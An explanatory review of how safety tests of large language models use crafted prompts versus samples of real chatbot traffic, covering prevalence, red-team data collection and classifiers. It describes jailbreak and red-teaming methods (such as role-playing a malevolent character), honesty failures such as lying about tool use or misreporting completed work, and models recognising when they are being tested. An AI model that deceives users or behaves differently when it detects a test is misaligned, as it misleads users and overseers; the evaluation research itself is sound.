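# Crafted prompts and real user conversations in testing the ethical behaviour of large language models

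## Two questions a safety test can answer

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that people use through a chat window. Developers test how a chatbot behaves before they release it, and outside researchers run their own tests. The tester usually puts together a set of prompts, which are messages a user might type, collects the model's reply to each, and marks every reply as acceptable or not under a stated rule of conduct. Because there can be many thousands of replies, testers often use a judge model, a second language model that labels replies according to written instructions. The failure rate is the share of replies that break the rule.

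Most of the prompts in such tests are crafted, meaning that a model or a person following instructions wrote them for the test. The alternative is real traffic, the conversations that people have with a deployed chatbot for their own purposes. The choice matters because a failure rate depends on the prompts used. The same model's failure rate can be accurately measured as 5% on one set of prompts and 0.05% on another.

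Most safety tests address two questions. Can anyone get the model to misbehave? And how often does it misbehave in ordinary use? *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), describes these as two intertwined goals of current testing: to stress a model in situations that users will almost never create, and to find out what goes wrong in deployment and how often.

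Someone who asks the "can" question is looking for a bad reply. One is enough to show that the model can fail, while a clean result covers only the prompts that the tester tried. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are a clear example. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's training to refuse.) An attacker converses with the model, adapts to its answers and tries again, up to *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n*. The score indicates how well the model resists a determined adversary, but not how many of the next million users will receive a bad answer.

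That second quantity is a proportion, so it needs a denominator. For example, OpenAI forecast in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with its model GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. A failure rate over a representative sample of real traffic is called prevalence, and it can't be calculated from a set of attack prompts, however large.

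### What "ethical behaviour" covers

Most people first think of safety as refusing to help with harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports tests of such refusals in sixteen policy areas and seven languages. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on these tests, so Anthropic also counts needless refusals in a companion set. This set covers the same sixteen areas with requests that sound sensitive but deserve an answer.

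The boundary between the two is not always clear. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model declined to name the dose for an injection but then explained how to make an injection safer. The graders apply a deliberately strict standard and flagged many such replies for their procedural detail, even when the replies discouraged drug use. A drug counsellor might well have found some of them acceptable.

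Honesty is another part, and it concerns the model's own conduct more than the user's request. According to *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), the failures that OpenAI tracks include lying about the use of tools, misrepresenting whether work is complete, concealing uncertainty and claiming real-world experiences. Fairness covers bias against social groups and, in Anthropic's tests, even-handedness on political questions. Care for vulnerable users covers children, people with eating disorders and people at risk of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI adds emotional reliance to its tests for users under 18, out of concern that a teenager will come to rely on the chatbot in place of other people.

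Moral advice is what a model tells someone who asks what they ought to do. Researchers have mostly studied it by testing whether models understand ethical norms. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models and put 23 of them under value alignment, a group that includes such tests. A model could do well on these tests and still give bad advice to someone who has described only one side of a quarrel with a sister.

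These six parts differ in how plainly the danger shows in the prompt. The danger is obvious in a request for a bomb recipe. In the conversations about self-harm and violence that OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, the user's intent typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. For honesty, the prompt may show no sign of danger, since a user who asks for a summary of a file can receive a lie about whether the model opened it.

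### Four sources of prompts

The oldest and still the largest group of test sets uses prompts written by hand. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) is a small and typical example. Its 100 prompts are split evenly across five areas of harm and between questions and commands. One author wrote them and the others revised them over several rounds, taking none from real users. Of the 144 datasets in the review by Röttger and colleagues, 70 are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. Another 26 consist of templates. HolisticBias, for instance, combines 26 sentence patterns with around 600 words and phrases that describe people. This produces 459,800 test cases, but their phrasing varies little.

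Language models write a growing share of test prompts. Of the 102 datasets released from 2023 on, 21 came entirely from language models, most often some version of GPT-3.5. Other tests combine human and model writing. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, for example, policy experts specify an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model then writes that user's messages.

The other two sources are easy to confuse because both begin with conversation logs, the stored records of what users and a chatbot wrote to each other. In the first, a tester picks the hard cases from the logs. OpenAI does this for its Challenging Prompts test sets, which it built around conversations where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. In the second, a tester samples the logs representatively, so that every eligible message has the same chance of selection. Williams and colleagues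 sample this way. For each message, they keep the conversation prefix, meaning everything up to and including that message, and have a new model write the next reply, a procedure known as replay.

Hard cases from the logs contain the spelling mistakes and missing context of messages users actually typed, which is an advantage over anything a researcher invents. But someone selected them because a model had failed on them, so they don't show how common such cases are. As OpenAI writes, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

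A subtler distortion is that a test set built from the failures of earlier models is hardest for those models, so a newer model may look better partly for that reason. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in the same card for a set of jailbreak prompts. The older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on them than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says was expected because the prompts were designed to break earlier models.

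One archive can serve both purposes. WildChat is a public set of about a million ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to release them in return for free access. Sheahan and Carroll point out that several research groups had already built benchmarks by selecting small numbers of difficult prompts from it. For their own study, they instead drew a random sample of about 100,000 conversations and had newer models write a new final reply to each. Readers of a test that "uses real conversations" therefore still need to know how the tester chose them.

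### Why the order of two models can reverse

The link between the two questions is a weighted sum. Divide traffic into types of prompt. Let *s* be the share of traffic that a type makes up and *f* the model's failure rate on that type. Then

$$\text{overall failure rate} = \sum_{i} s_i \times f_i$$

or, in words, the share of traffic times the failure rate on that type, added up over all types. A test on a single type gives one *f*. Without the shares it cannot give the total.

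An invented example shows what can go wrong. Model A fails on 2% of overtly harmful prompts and model B on 4%, so a tester with a crafted set of such prompts would reasonably choose A. Suppose that in real traffic 1% of turns are overtly harmful and 10% are ambiguous requests for advice. A fails on 1% of the ambiguous requests and B on 0.2%. Neither model fails on the remaining turns.

| Type of turn (invented figures) | Share of traffic | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Adds to A's total | Adds to B's total |
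|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtly harmful request | 1% | 2% | 4% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Ambiguous request for advice | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Everything else | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All traffic | 100% | | | 0.12% | 0.06% |

Over a million turns, A produces 1,200 bad replies and B produces 600. This reverses their ranking on the crafted test, even though that test accurately measured how the models respond to crafted prompts.

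The tester needs to include ambiguous requests, and in roughly the right proportion. If the set is half overtly harmful and half ambiguous requests, A fails on 1.5% of it and B on 2.1%, so A still ranks higher. With these failure rates, B does better only where ambiguous requests are more than two and a half times as common as overtly harmful ones. In the invented traffic, they are ten times as common. A set can therefore contain every relevant type of request, in users' own words, and still rank the models wrongly because the proportions are wrong.

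A may still be the better model, because the sum counts every failure equally, and a reply that helps somebody hurt a stranger may be far worse than a piece of poor advice. If a failure on an overtly harmful prompt is more than four times as bad as a failure on an ambiguous one, A is preferable. Prevalence data can show how often each kind of prompt occurs, but the severity of each kind of failure has to be judged separately.

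OpenAI found something close to the reversal in practice when it assessed how its models handle sexual content. On hard prompts, the share of permissible replies rose slightly, from 94.4% for GPT-5.5 to 94.8% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI forecast that violations in real traffic would also rise, from 0.05% of turns to 0.07%. Neither change is strong evidence. The difference on the hard prompts is tiny and may be noise. The forecast rise was statistically significant at the lenient 10% level, and OpenAI did not correct for comparing several categories at once. The gap in scale between the two measures does not depend on these small differences. Both models failed on more than 5% of the hard prompts, roughly seventy to a hundred times the forecast rates.

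Reweighting the results from crafted prompts by the true shares can give a wrong estimate. The formula needs *f* to be the failure rate on the prompts of that type that users send, and a model may treat a researcher's idea of an ambiguous request for advice quite differently from a user's. In a representative sample, each type appears in about its true proportion and in users' own words, so the plain average over the sample estimates the whole sum without anyone having to list the types. Rare events hardly appear in such a sample, which is one reason stress tests remain necessary.

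The failure rate also depends on the instructions and safeguards added to the model. Anthropic ran its harmful requests on Claude Fable 5.1 twice, once on the model alone and once with the standing instructions it receives on the company's consumer site. The model failed on 5.33% of the prompts without the instructions and 0.47% with them, so the instructions reduced the failure rate by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI runs its Challenging Prompts without the safeguards used in its products, so the results describe the model alone rather than the product people use.

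### How testers came to rely on crafted prompts

The earliest datasets in the review by Röttger and colleagues date from 2018 and test for gender bias in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Bias remained the main subject until 2021. In many of these tests, the model had to fill in a missing word or finish a sentence, which suited the models of the time. There was also no large collection of chatbot conversations to draw on.

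When OpenAI opened its models to outside programmers in 2020, it expected the main misuse to be political disinformation, but much of the misuse it found took other forms, such as spam for dubious medical products and the role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that existing benchmarks were "often not reflective of the safety and misuse risks we see in practice." According to a footnote, some datasets were too narrow, for example measuring only bias about occupations, while others grouped everything under "toxicity". Many left out the context of use, or relied on multiple-choice questions when real users ask for free text. The prompts also differed in style from those real users write.

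The number of datasets published each year then grew quickly, from 17 in 2022 to 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024, but Röttger and colleagues found that "very few" of the 144 contained natural interactions between users and models. Reusing old prompts probably helped keep such interactions rare, since 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their prompts from older ones.

OpenAI, meanwhile, reported near-perfect scores on its standard test with GPT-5 in 2025. It said that the test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety, and moved to harder prompts from its own logs. It described the new conversations as "representative of production data". By July 2026, when it published the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed this to the much more accurate "representative of challenging examples from production data". That card also reports a forecast from a uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations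 alongside the scores on the hard prompts.

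## What people write when told to write problematic prompts

A crafted test set usually begins with a list of harms. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, is typical. Its designers drew up categories and subcategories of harm, then searched companies' safety policies and reports of real incidents for "unsafe triggers", the smallest concrete elements that make a request unsafe. They had one of Google's Gemini models suggest more triggers, then filtered out near-duplicates. They kept people in charge of the last stage, although they thought software could have handled the whole process.

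People who write problematic prompts for a test start each one with a harm in mind, while users start with a need and have probably never heard of the category their request would fall into. The test's designers can widen this difference through their later decisions about what to tell the writers, how to pay them, which prompts to discard, and whether to test single messages or whole conversations.

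### What instructions do to writers

The clearest evidence on how instructions affect what people write comes from outside safety research. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 tests of language understanding with questions written by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The workers first saw about eight example questions on average. In a typical test, about 73% of the examples shared one pattern of wording, as did about 61% of the questions the workers then wrote. For a test about the duration of events, all three examples used "how long", and so did almost 88% of the workers' questions, though "for how much time" would have worked as well.

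The examples shown to the workers were at least partly responsible for the dominant patterns. For two of the tests, the researchers compared questions collected with and without examples, and the dominant pattern was much less frequent when the workers had seen none. "How long" may also be common because it is how people usually ask about duration.

Instructions also influence what people write about. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each of them for six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant or representative of their values, and two had to be about something people in their community would disagree about. Participants raised significantly different topics depending on the instruction, although their rate of pay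 was the same. Even the unrestricted conversations aren't quite real user conversations, since participants were paid £9 an hour to take part.

Researchers saw a similar effect when they asked for offensive text. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), some workers had to write offensive messages that a detection program would miss. They wrote less bullying and more attacks on protected groups than workers on the standard version of the task. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), workers tried to provoke a chatbot into offensive replies, and most of their own offensive language was hate speech, personal attacks or insults without swear words. These are sensible ways to provoke a chatbot, but we can learn little from them about what people write when they aren't trying to provoke one.

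### Anthropic's red team

The best-documented historical case is Anthropic's 2022 study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. Anthropic recruited 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, both online marketplaces for freelance work.

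The workers' job was to get an AI assistant "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The researchers showed them a short list of example topics but left the choice to them, asking only that they be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. Before starting, each worker briefly described their plan in writing. At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one, which gave the worker two chances per turn to get a harmful reply. Most conversations lasted one to four turns.

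The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, which is a failure rate on attack prompts and not an estimate of prevalence.

The way workers were paid also affected the data. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour, but those on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so faster workers earned more. Some of them used the template "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", changing X and Y to produce many attacks with little thought. Ganguli and colleagues attributed this to the incentive to complete as many tasks as possible in the time available, and warned that many of the attacks were redundant.

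Professionals who protect users and moderators at technology companies had advised the researchers to pay workers for their time, because quotas add to the stress of handling harmful material. The researchers did this for the people who reviewed the finished conversations, but paid the Mechanical Turk attackers by the piece. Hourly pay would probably have improved the data as well, though it would have created the opposite problem of workers taking too long.

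About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. The main comparisons between models still held when the researchers adjusted for unusually prolific and unusually skilled workers. But the collection is a limited guide to what people might ask a chatbot, because it mostly records the ideas of those 50 people. The workers were also not representative of the public. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, about two-thirds had a college degree and none was aged 18 to 24.

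To see which harms the workers had gone after, reviewers labelled a random sample of 1,000 attacks with up to two of 20 topics each. The five most common were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse were all less common, much as one would expect when people are asked for obnoxious and offensive things. The researchers had also, rightly, encouraged workers to choose only topics they could tolerate, which may well have reduced the number of attacks about self-harm or child abuse. Harms that are rare in this dataset can therefore still come up often among users.

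Some attacks never occurred to the workers. The models had been trained partly on Python code, yet the researchers saw no attempt to obtain malicious programs. They could have mentioned code in the instructions, but had kept these as open as possible to encourage creativity. Anthropic's staff also found successful attacks that were missing from the published data, such as asking the assistant to play a malevolent character. Writers given detailed instructions produce what the designers already had in mind, while those given loose ones produce whatever they think of first. Ganguli and colleagues admitted that they did not know the right balance.

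### What a filter for moral words removes

A prompt set can also be slanted even if none of its prompts were written for it. Ziems, Yu and colleagues took the questions for *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022) from AskReddit, a forum where people ask each other open-ended questions. These are neither crafted prompts nor real traffic, because people asked them for their own reasons, but not to a chatbot.

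The researchers began with nearly five million questions. They kept a question only if both it and its top answer on Reddit contained a word from a dictionary of moral vocabulary and a word from a list of strongly subjective terms. This left 217,700 questions, a little over 4%. They put each one to three chatbots of the time, which produced 653,100 replies. They kept a reply only if it contained a moral word and a trained classifier judged that its content was moral or immoral and that it made sense as an answer. About 93,500 question-and-reply pairs remained, and annotators worked on some 38,000 of them.

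This was reasonable for the researchers' own purpose. They wanted annotators to write "rules of thumb" that explain why a reply seems right or wrong, such as "Breaking the law is wrong", and most questions on Reddit give an annotator nothing to write about. One of the remaining questions is "Do you believe all life is of equal value?"

People often describe everyday moral problems without using moral vocabulary. For example, someone might ask, "My neighbour is 84 and gives me £20 every time I carry her shopping in. Do I keep taking it?" That question could easily contain no words from one of the two lists, and so be excluded. Even if it passed, the top answer on Reddit would also have to pass.

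The filter on replies is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the corpus to test conduct. If a chatbot answered the question about the neighbour with advice on carrying heavy bags, it would miss the moral point, which is one way to give bad moral advice. But the reply would probably contain no moral word, so the filter would delete it. The corpus therefore underrepresents replies that fail to notice the moral issue, compared with those that address it well or badly.

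### An early warning

Paid writers can also be too nice to give a realistic test. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), by Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, introduced quick checks for researchers about to release a chatbot. One check used 180 excerpts from conversations between crowdworkers who were told to chat pleasantly and avoid offensive language. The researchers warned that text from paid crowdworkers was "likely different from the domain in which a model might be deployed". They therefore added 180 Twitter messages, a setting they called "real world noise", and compared how often five chatbots gave replies that at least one of three automatic tools flagged as unsafe.

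| Chatbot | Flagged after crowdworkers' chat (of 180) | Flagged after Twitter messages (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, smaller version | 2 (1.1%) | 30 (16.7%) |
| BlenderBot, larger version | 5 (2.8%) | 27 (15.0%) |
| DialoGPT | 16 (8.9%) | 24 (13.3%) |
| GPT-2 | 23 (12.8%) | 20 (11.1%) |
| Kuki | 11 (6.1%) | 17 (9.4%) |

Both versions of BlenderBot did far worse on the Twitter messages than on the crowdworkers' chat. DialoGPT and Kuki also did worse, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and GPT-2 did slightly better. The smaller BlenderBot looked more than ten times as safe as GPT-2 on the crowdworkers' chat but somewhat less safe than GPT-2 on the Twitter messages.

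These figures call for some caution. A tweet is addressed to the public rather than to a chatbot, and it stands alone, whereas the crowdworkers' excerpts could run to several turns. The tools were also poor. The classifier, which did most of the flagging, was right about 69% of the time on a separate set of 500 messages and caught only half of the unsafe ones. It also flagged a chatbot for saying it preferred whiskey to wine. Still, the warning has held up well. Paid workers supplied unusually mild text here and unusually hostile text to Anthropic, and in both cases they were following instructions.

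### Safety benchmarks in 2026

Most published safety tests look for risks their designers expected to find. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them (81%) test only predefined risks. Another 33 look for new forms of risks that researchers already understand, and only two look for entirely unforeseen ones. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indications of a trend, but the imbalance is large enough that it would remain even if many benchmarks were miscoded.

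They also found that 79% of the benchmarks score safety only as pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. 68% rely on single-turn exchanges, so they can't detect a conversation that goes wrong gradually. Only about a third of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

Even when a benchmark covers a category, the prompts within it can differ in important ways. Yu and colleagues cite an analysis in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, including practical planning and role-play in stories. A novelist and someone with a real plan may need very different replies, so a single failure rate for the whole category would be hard to interpret.

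According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), popular sets of harmful prompts are full of overtly alarming words and near-duplicates. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents a safety filter for Southeast Asian languages, cites earlier research showing that sets written by language models often phrase harmful items as commands and safe ones as questions. A model could do well on such a set by learning to classify commands as harmful. The developers of SEA-Guard therefore deleted the training examples that a simple program could classify confidently from the words alone, ignoring their order. This cut their data from a million examples per language to 870,000.

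### What crafted sets tend to lack

Crafted sets tend to lack prompts with an unstated purpose. A user may ask how to see when a friend was last online and give no reason. The user could be worried, curious or jealous, and the chatbot has to answer without knowing. Anthropic's attackers, by contrast, had to write down what they intended to do before they began.

Requests with mixed motives are also hard to fit into a list of harms. Someone might want help writing a bad review of a café that served her cold soup and also sacked her cousin. The request is partly fair comment and partly revenge. A writer who has to fill a category called "harassment" will probably leave out the legitimate complaint about the soup.

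Single-turn tests can also miss failures that depend on long context. Suppose a user planning a family dinner mentions in his first message that his nephew can't eat nuts. Forty messages later he asks for a dessert, and the chatbot suggests an almond cake. The last message is harmless, and a test that contained only that message would record the almond cake as a good reply.

Test writers find it difficult to fake personal stakes. A man who asks whether to lend his brother money for the third time may act on the answer that evening, and he'll describe his brother in a way that favours the decision he is already leaning towards. A test writer who invents the same situation has no reason to slant the description. Röttger and colleagues make the related argument that researchers' current focus on jailbreaks may reflect how sophisticated attackers behave, but misses the risks to vulnerable people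 who mean no harm.

Finally, ordinary tasks can go wrong. For example, a user asks for the total of her travel expenses, and the chatbot, unable to open her spreadsheet, makes up a plausible figure. People told to write problematic prompts would not write this one, because there is nothing wrong with the request.

Designers can build some of this into their prompts, but only the patterns they think of. Yu and colleagues wrote a small benchmark about teenagers' mental health, with prompts in which the teenager only hints at the problem, presents it as fiction or reveals it over several turns. Researchers still have to measure how far crafted prompts differ from real ones overall, because a list of plausible gaps can't show how large the difference is.

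### Why designers still write prompts

Crafted prompts can ensure that a test covers rare harms, provided somebody assigns those topics. If a violation occurs once in 100,000 turns, a tester would need about 100,000 real turns to expect to see one case, whereas a writer can produce dozens of relevant prompts in an afternoon. But when Anthropic's workers chose their own topics, they produced comparatively little on several of the gravest. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that attackers follow a list of harms for some attacks and choose freely for others.

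Fixed prompts also make models easier to compare. If every developer runs the same ones, a difference in scores can't come from a difference in users. Developers have made less use of this advantage than they could. Röttger and colleagues reviewed the 29 releases behind the 50 top-ranked models on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Developers reported safety results for only 16 of these releases, and for 11 of those they relied at least partly on their own undisclosed data. Across all 29 releases they used just 14 open safety datasets, six of them only once. The scores weren't comparable, for reasons other than the use of real conversations.

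Designers can also point out that a crafted prompt needn't expose anybody's private life. This is largely true, but some care is still necessary. Anthropic told its workers not to include personal details about themselves, and before publication it still filtered the conversations for addresses, phone numbers and similar details and removed every match. The model had invented some of these details, but the researchers couldn't easily check them all. The workers knew from the start that Anthropic might publish their conversations without their names, whereas people who ask a chatbot about a debt or a diagnosis are not usually writing for publication.

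## Measuring how far test prompts are from real ones

Kaur argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that a clean test result is weak evidence about deployment unless the test prompts resemble what users send. An evaluator with a set of crafted prompts and a sample of real conversations can check the resemblance by training a classifier to tell the two apart, measuring how well a tool built on other data works on real prompts, or asking a language model whether transcripts come from a test.

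### Guessing where a conversation came from

In 2011 Torralba and Efros found that a program could often tell which collection a photograph belonged to from the photograph alone, because each collection had a distinctive look. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) repeats the experiment with seven public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. Six record more or less voluntary use: two releases of WildChat, two collections from public sites where people try out and compare models (LMSYS-Chat-1M and Arena), and two collections of chats that users chose to share (ShareChat and ShareGPT). The seventh, HH-RLHF, contains conversations that Anthropic paid crowdworkers to hold under instructions.

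The researchers kept only English conversations, removed duplicates and deleted clues to the source, such as the tags that stand in for people's names. They also replaced every chatbot reply with a placeholder, leaving only the user's words. They then used a language model to convert each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content. They trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the source from those numbers, using 40,000 conversations from each collection, and tested it on 7,000 others.

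The classifier identified the right collection 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Its accuracy was highest on the crowdworkers' conversations (86.0%) and lowest on the larger WildChat release (25.7%), which it most often confused with the smaller one.

Conversation length explained little of the classifier's accuracy. In a version with three collections, where chance is 33.3%, the classifier scored 72.5% from all the user's messages but only 38.8% from the number of turns and words alone. It scored 68.8% from the first message alone, so most of the difference is already there when the user opens the conversation.

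For an evaluator with one crafted set and one real one, the results for pairs are more useful. Chance is 50% here.

| Pair of collections | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| WildChat, smaller and larger release | 62.8% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and Arena | 77.4% |
| WildChat (smaller) and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.7% |
| ShareChat and ShareGPT | 86.8% |
| WildChat (larger) and ShareChat | 90.3% |
| Arena and HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 96.5% |
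| ShareGPT and HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 97.1% |

Collections of real conversations differ a good deal from one another, so telling a crafted set from a real one with 85% accuracy would not show that the crafted set is unrealistic. The evaluator needs a second real collection for comparison. The crafted set is a concern if it is clearly easier to tell apart from a real collection than the two real collections are from each other. This is true of HH-RLHF, since accuracy was 95% or more for every pair that included it.

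HH-RLHF was also the most predictable collection. Suh and Chang trained one model per collection to write the user's side of a conversation, then measured how well each model predicted users' messages in all seven collections. The HH-RLHF model predicted its own collection better than any other model predicted its own, but it had the worst score on each of the other six. Suh and Chang suggest that formulaic crowdworker prompts may be one reason, which would fit Parmar and colleagues' finding that some crowdworkers copy the wording of their examples.

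A designer who copies the mix of topics in real traffic might close only a small part of the gap. Suh and Chang tried something similar with WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT. They had a model label each conversation by topic, what the user wanted done and how later messages followed from earlier ones. Then they picked subsets in which these labels and the lengths occurred in the same proportions. Accuracy on pairs fell by only 3.0 to 6.0 points and stayed between 74.9% and 83.2%. Matching topic and purpose alone lowered it by about three and a half points.

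This part of the analysis excludes HH-RLHF, so the result strictly applies only to real collections, though nothing suggests that crafted prompts would be easier to match. The result is another reason to distrust prevalence estimates made by reweighting crafted prompts.

The check can't show whether a difference matters. If one set used British spelling and the other American, a classifier would separate them easily, but a chatbot would probably behave the same on both. The check also doesn't explain why the sets differ. HH-RLHF is the only one of the seven collections that used crowdworkers, but their pay and instructions may not be the only reason it stands out. It also predates ChatGPT, so the crowdworkers were talking to weaker models at a time when few people had used a chatbot. Still, there is some evidence that separability has consequences. Across all 21 pairs, the easier two collections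 were to tell apart, the worse a model trained on one predicted the users in the other, with a correlation of 0.80 or 0.86 depending on the base model.

The method is cheap enough for most evaluators. With only 400 conversations per collection, the three-way classifier still reached 65.3%.

Kaur used an even simpler measure, the average similarity between prompts, to compare AdvBench and HarmBench, two popular sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to each other, depending on the method, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. Any collection on a narrow subject would show the same pattern, even one of real users' questions about their tax returns, so the gap alone doesn't show that the benchmark prompts are unrealistic. Kaur also warns that the figures cover only ordinary use. A set of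 attack prompts could be far from ordinary traffic but close to what real attackers send, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

### Trying a detector on real prompts

If a program that detects toxic messages (hateful, abusive or similarly unwanted ones) works well on its developers' data but fails on real prompts, that data lacked something that matters for the job. This makes testing the program on real prompts a more practical check than using a classifier that may be picking up spelling.

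The classic example, *TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), took a random sample of the opening messages people sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. An automatic tool set aside messages that were almost certainly harmless, and four of the researchers labelled the rest. Of the 10,166 messages in the finished set, 7.1% were toxic.

With so few toxic messages, plain accuracy is a useless score, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 93% of the time. Researchers therefore use F1, which combines two other measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged messages that really are toxic. Recall, *R*, is the share of toxic messages that the detector flags. Then

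$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

usually multiplied by 100. The score is high only if both parts are. A detector that flagged every message in a set with 7.1% toxic ones would have perfect recall and an F1 of only 13.

Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model on six older toxicity datasets, first separately and then together, and tested it on the Vicuna messages. The model trained on all six datasets had a precision of 50.2%, a recall of 37.2% and an F1 of 42.7. When they trained the model on real Vicuna messages instead, it had a precision of 75.9%, a recall of 68.7% and an F1 of 72.1. The difference was largest for jailbreaks. The model trained on all six datasets caught 5.1% of them, while the model trained on real messages caught 83.5%.

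Adding training data of the wrong kind didn't improve detection. The model trained on the combined data did worse than the one trained on ConvAbuse alone, which scored 51.6. ConvAbuse contains abuse from conversations with chat systems, so it was probably the closest of the six datasets to the Vicuna messages. A detector trained on one of the others, a set of film reviews, scored zero.

Lin and colleagues point out that people on social media mostly state their views, whereas people talking to a chatbot ask questions and give instructions. The request "Please give me ten reasons not to rent my flat to a Polish family" is politely worded, so a program trained to detect toxicity from insults on social media could easily miss it.

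Some of the gap may come from the labels rather than the prompts, because each dataset defines toxicity differently and a model trained on the researchers' own labels could learn their definition. Lin and colleagues also tested only on messages that people had labelled. They expected this to make little difference, but leaving out the easy harmless messages removes some chances for a false alarm. Most of the older data came from social media or similar sources, so the experiment shows that data from elsewhere transfer badly to chatbot traffic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of crafting prompts.

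Detectors have improved a great deal since then, and the gap has narrowed. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained one detector design separately on each of three datasets and tested each version on all three. AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix are general safety datasets, and the third is a later release of ToxicChat. The table gives the F1 scores.

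| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On ToxicChat, a detector trained on other data now scores 13 or 14 points lower than one trained on real messages, compared with 29 points lower in 2023. A detector trained on one of the two general datasets and tested on the other loses only about 6 points, so real chatbot traffic still differs somewhat from them. The version trained on ToxicChat also loses 9 points on AEGIS2.0 and 15 on WildGuardMix, though some of that may reflect how few training examples ToxicChat has. In the same comparison, other recent detectors that reason about a prompt before labelling it score between 68 and 82 on ToxicChat, and the best of them was also trained on ToxicChat.

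*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a detector trained on more than a million generated prompts, reports that such prompts tend to look too clean. They are grammatical, explicit and unlike real traffic, and a detector can learn those features instead of the policy. To prevent this, the developers look up an existing prompt on a similar subject, often a real one, and have the generator imitate its length, tone and vocabulary. They also generate a harmful request and a harmless one together in the same style, so that the detector can't use style to tell them apart. People writing crafted test sets could use the same methods.

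An evaluator can also run this check on a judge model. If people label a few hundred replies from real conversations, the evaluator can compare the judge's precision and recall on those replies with its precision and recall on the crafted set.

### Asking a model whether it is in a test

A model may also detect that a crafted prompt comes from a test. This ability is called test recognition or, in many papers, evaluation awareness.

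Williams and colleagues measured how far test prompts are from real ones by having GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own conversations. The transcripts came from real ChatGPT conversations, replayed ones and six groups of traditional tests. The researchers gave each full transcript, with no other context, to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. The copy classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones.

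The check needs real conversations because, without them, a model that answered "evaluation" to everything would seem very good at recognising test prompts. Some of the 5.38% of real conversations labelled "evaluation" may not really be mistakes, since in many of them users were informally testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

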